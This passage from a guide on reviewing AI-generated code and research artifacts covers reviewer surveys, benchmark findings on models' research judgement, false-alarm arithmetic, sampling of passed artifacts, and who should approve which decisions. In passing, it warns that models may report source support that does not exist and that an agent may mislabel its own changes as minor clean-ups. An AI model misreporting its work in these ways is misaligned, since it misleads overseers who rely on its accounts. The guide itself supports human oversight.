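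The answers also depended on the kind of change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the survey, reports how many respondents would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks. For AI-written code, 74% would probably accept a simple clean-up, but only 20% would accept a restructuring described as leaving the program's behaviour unchanged. For human-written code, the figures were 86% and 52%. The restructuring is riskier because the existing tests may not cover the behaviour it changes by accident.

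Respondents wanted small changes, evidence that someone had run the code, and a person who understood it and would maintain it. For the asthma project, the analyst could supply a test with two hospitals in one district, explain why the code adds up their admissions, and agree to fix the script if the authority changes its file format. These would save a reviewer more time than a long description by the agent.

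The survey recorded what reviewers think they do. Respondents also answered the question about AI-written changes after the one about human-written changes, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues that the survey cites, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

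### Whether the work is worth doing

Tests do little to show whether a new feature or research project is worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such judgements about AI safety research proposals. It included no code reviews, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model passes if it picks the proposal that researcher scored higher.

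Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, at 60%, and the others were close enough to 50% to be indistinguishable from chance. The test has so few pairs that each score could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so the models are hard to rank.

The 77% figure overstates how consistent experts usually are, because the researchers kept only clear-cut pairs. Before the discussions, the experts' preferences agreed just 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. It reached 68% only among revised judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in. An auditor who asks for a second opinion should also ask how sure each reviewer is.

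The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post for *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Fable scored higher with more effort, and only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Baig and colleagues found that some of the models' errors came from giving too much credit to proposals that answered the research question directly, although the instructions said not to focus on this. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

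Models also fall short of researchers when they write the proposals themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computing went on to write. The models often found the same general topics but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on chance of success. Researchers can follow poor fashions, so matching their choices doesn't necessarily mean having good ideas.

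### Experts make mistakes too

The maintainers in METR's experiment turned down 32% of the human-written changes, although other people had already accepted every one. Most of these disagreements were probably about finishing touches, because the maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Experts on research software can disagree even more, as the two who scored the 75 medical skills did.

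Reviewers also miss faults in code that is hard to follow. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers were more likely to accept an incorrect revision when the code was more complex. Agents can quickly produce large, complicated changes, so asking them for smaller ones may improve review accuracy more than asking reviewers to be careful.

Even reference answers written by experts can be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of the error cases they examined to errors in the benchmarks themselves. These errors, together with faulty grading, made the models look substantially worse at physics than they were. In two of the benchmarks, the experts repaired questions by correcting the reference solution or adding a missing assumption.

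An auditor shouldn't automatically side with the expert when an expert and a check disagree. If the expert says North had 110 admissions and the program returns 50, someone can add up the hospital rows. A reviewer who rejects an artifact should likewise give a reason that another person can verify, such as an input that produces a wrong answer or a passage that contradicts the claim. When no such test exists, as with the choice of a research question, a second reviewer is the best protection available.

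### How many flags reviewers can handle

The share of defective artifacts matters as much as the accuracy of the check. Suppose a check screens 1,000 artifacts, catches 90% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A person then spends half an hour reviewing each flagged artifact.

| | 200 defective | 20 defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective artifacts flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Sound artifacts flagged | 80 | 98 |
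| All flagged artifacts | 260 | 116 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Artifacts that pass | 740 | 884 |
| Defective artifacts among them | 20 | 2 |
| Review time | 130 hours | 58 hours |
| Review time per defect caught | 43 minutes | 3.2 hours |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. In general, if *p* is the share of artifacts that are defective, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of sound artifacts that it flags, then:

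```
share flagged          = d × p + f × (1 − p)
share of flags correct = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))
```

When the number of defective artifacts falls by 90%, review time falls by only 55%, because most flags then come from sound artifacts. This can easily happen after agents improve.

With 20 defective artifacts, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would reduce the flags from 116 to about 38 and the review time to 19 hours. Raising detection from 90% to 100% instead would catch two more defects and add an hour of review. The first change saves time, but the second is better if either of those two defects could seriously harm someone.

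The table assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they recognise 90% of the defective artifacts and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, and that their errors are unrelated to those of the check. With 200 defective artifacts, they would reject about 170, of which 8 would be sound. With 20, they would reject about 26, of which roughly 10 would be sound, and release about two of the defective artifacts that the check had caught. When defects are rare, a second opinion is worth getting before a final rejection.

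### Sampling artifacts that passed

Reviewers should examine a random sample of the artifacts that passed the check as well as those it flagged, because a team that reviews only flagged artifacts can't tell how many defects the check misses. Preferably, the two groups are mixed so that reviewers don't know which artifacts were flagged.

If 200 artifacts are defective, 740 artifacts pass, including 20 defective ones. A random sample of 100 that passed has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 20. If only 20 artifacts are defective, 884 pass, including two defective ones, and a random sample of 100 will miss both about 79% of the time.

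If reviewers find no defects in a sample of 100 artifacts that passed, the others that passed could still include up to 24 defective ones, at 95% confidence. Reviewing the sample would take 50 hours, nearly as long as reviewing all 116 flagged artifacts.

A small team can spread the work out by sampling 25 artifacts from each of 12 similar batches. If all 300 are sound, the defect rate among artifacts that pass is probably below 1%. The team has to start counting again if it changes the check or if its agents change enough to make different mistakes.

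Random sampling works well for estimating the miss rate, but it is slow to find rare defects. To find them faster, reviewers should first examine the artifacts whose failure would do the most harm and look for faults that the check wasn't built to find. The team should leave these reviews out of its estimate of the miss rate, because the artifacts reviewed aren't a representative sample.

### Dividing the decisions

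A fixed check can decide a question if the answer doesn't depend on what the artifact is for. For example, it can determine whether a package exists, but not whether it is the right package. When a program can find most of the likely faults but can't tell which matter, it is worth calling in an expert after the program flags something. Some faults leave nothing for a program to flag, so an expert has to check every artifact for them.

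| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code parse, do its packages exist, and does it install? | Fixed check | The answer doesn't depend on the purpose |
| Do two runs agree, and do the reported numbers match the saved results? | Fixed check, with limits set by an expert | A program can compare numbers, but someone has to decide which differences matter |
| Is a failed test a real fault? | Expert after a flag | The test may require something that nobody asked for |
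| Does a security warning or known vulnerability matter here? | Expert after a flag | The danger depends on how people will use the artifact |
| Is a package suspicious, or its licence unsuitable? | Expert after a flag, with a lawyer for disputed licences | Many new packages are legitimate, and licence labels can be wrong |
| Does the change duplicate other work? | Maintainer after a flag | A search can find similar changes, but the maintainer has to choose between them |
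| Does a source support a minor claim? | Expert after a model's first reading, plus a sample of the claims it passed | Models may report support that isn't there |
| Does a source support a main claim? | Expert, always | A mistake could overturn the conclusion |
| Are the data and definitions right for the question? | Expert, always | The wrong data can produce a normal-looking result |
| Do the method and the conclusion hold up? | Expert, always | Code that runs correctly can still use an unsuitable method |
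| Is the artifact wanted, and who will maintain it? | Maintainer or owner, always | Someone has to accept the work and the responsibility |
| Can it go out with a known fault? | Owner, always | Someone has to weigh the benefit against the harm to users |

A model reviewer can help with any of these decisions by finding evidence, but given the results on the Django patches, its approval shouldn't replace an expert's. The asthma project may need more than one expert. A programmer can judge a security warning, but someone who knows hospital records should check what counts as an asthma admission, and an epidemiologist should read the paragraph on pollution.

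Experts needn't fully review every small edit. If the epidemiologist has approved the method, that approval can stand after a spelling correction in the documentation, but a change to the definition of an admission would need a new one. The team should write down in advance which changes require new approval, because an agent may wrongly describe its own work as a minor clean-up.

Some open-source projects already require human involvement in AI contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement, 78% allowed AI-assisted work, and 51% required contributors to disclose it.

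Medical software and regulated research may also have legal requirements that a project's own policy can't waive. Before the audit, the team should look up the current rules for its country and type of product to find out who must approve a release and what records that person has to keep. If the rules require a named person's approval, the audit should block the release until that person approves it, even if every automated check has passed.
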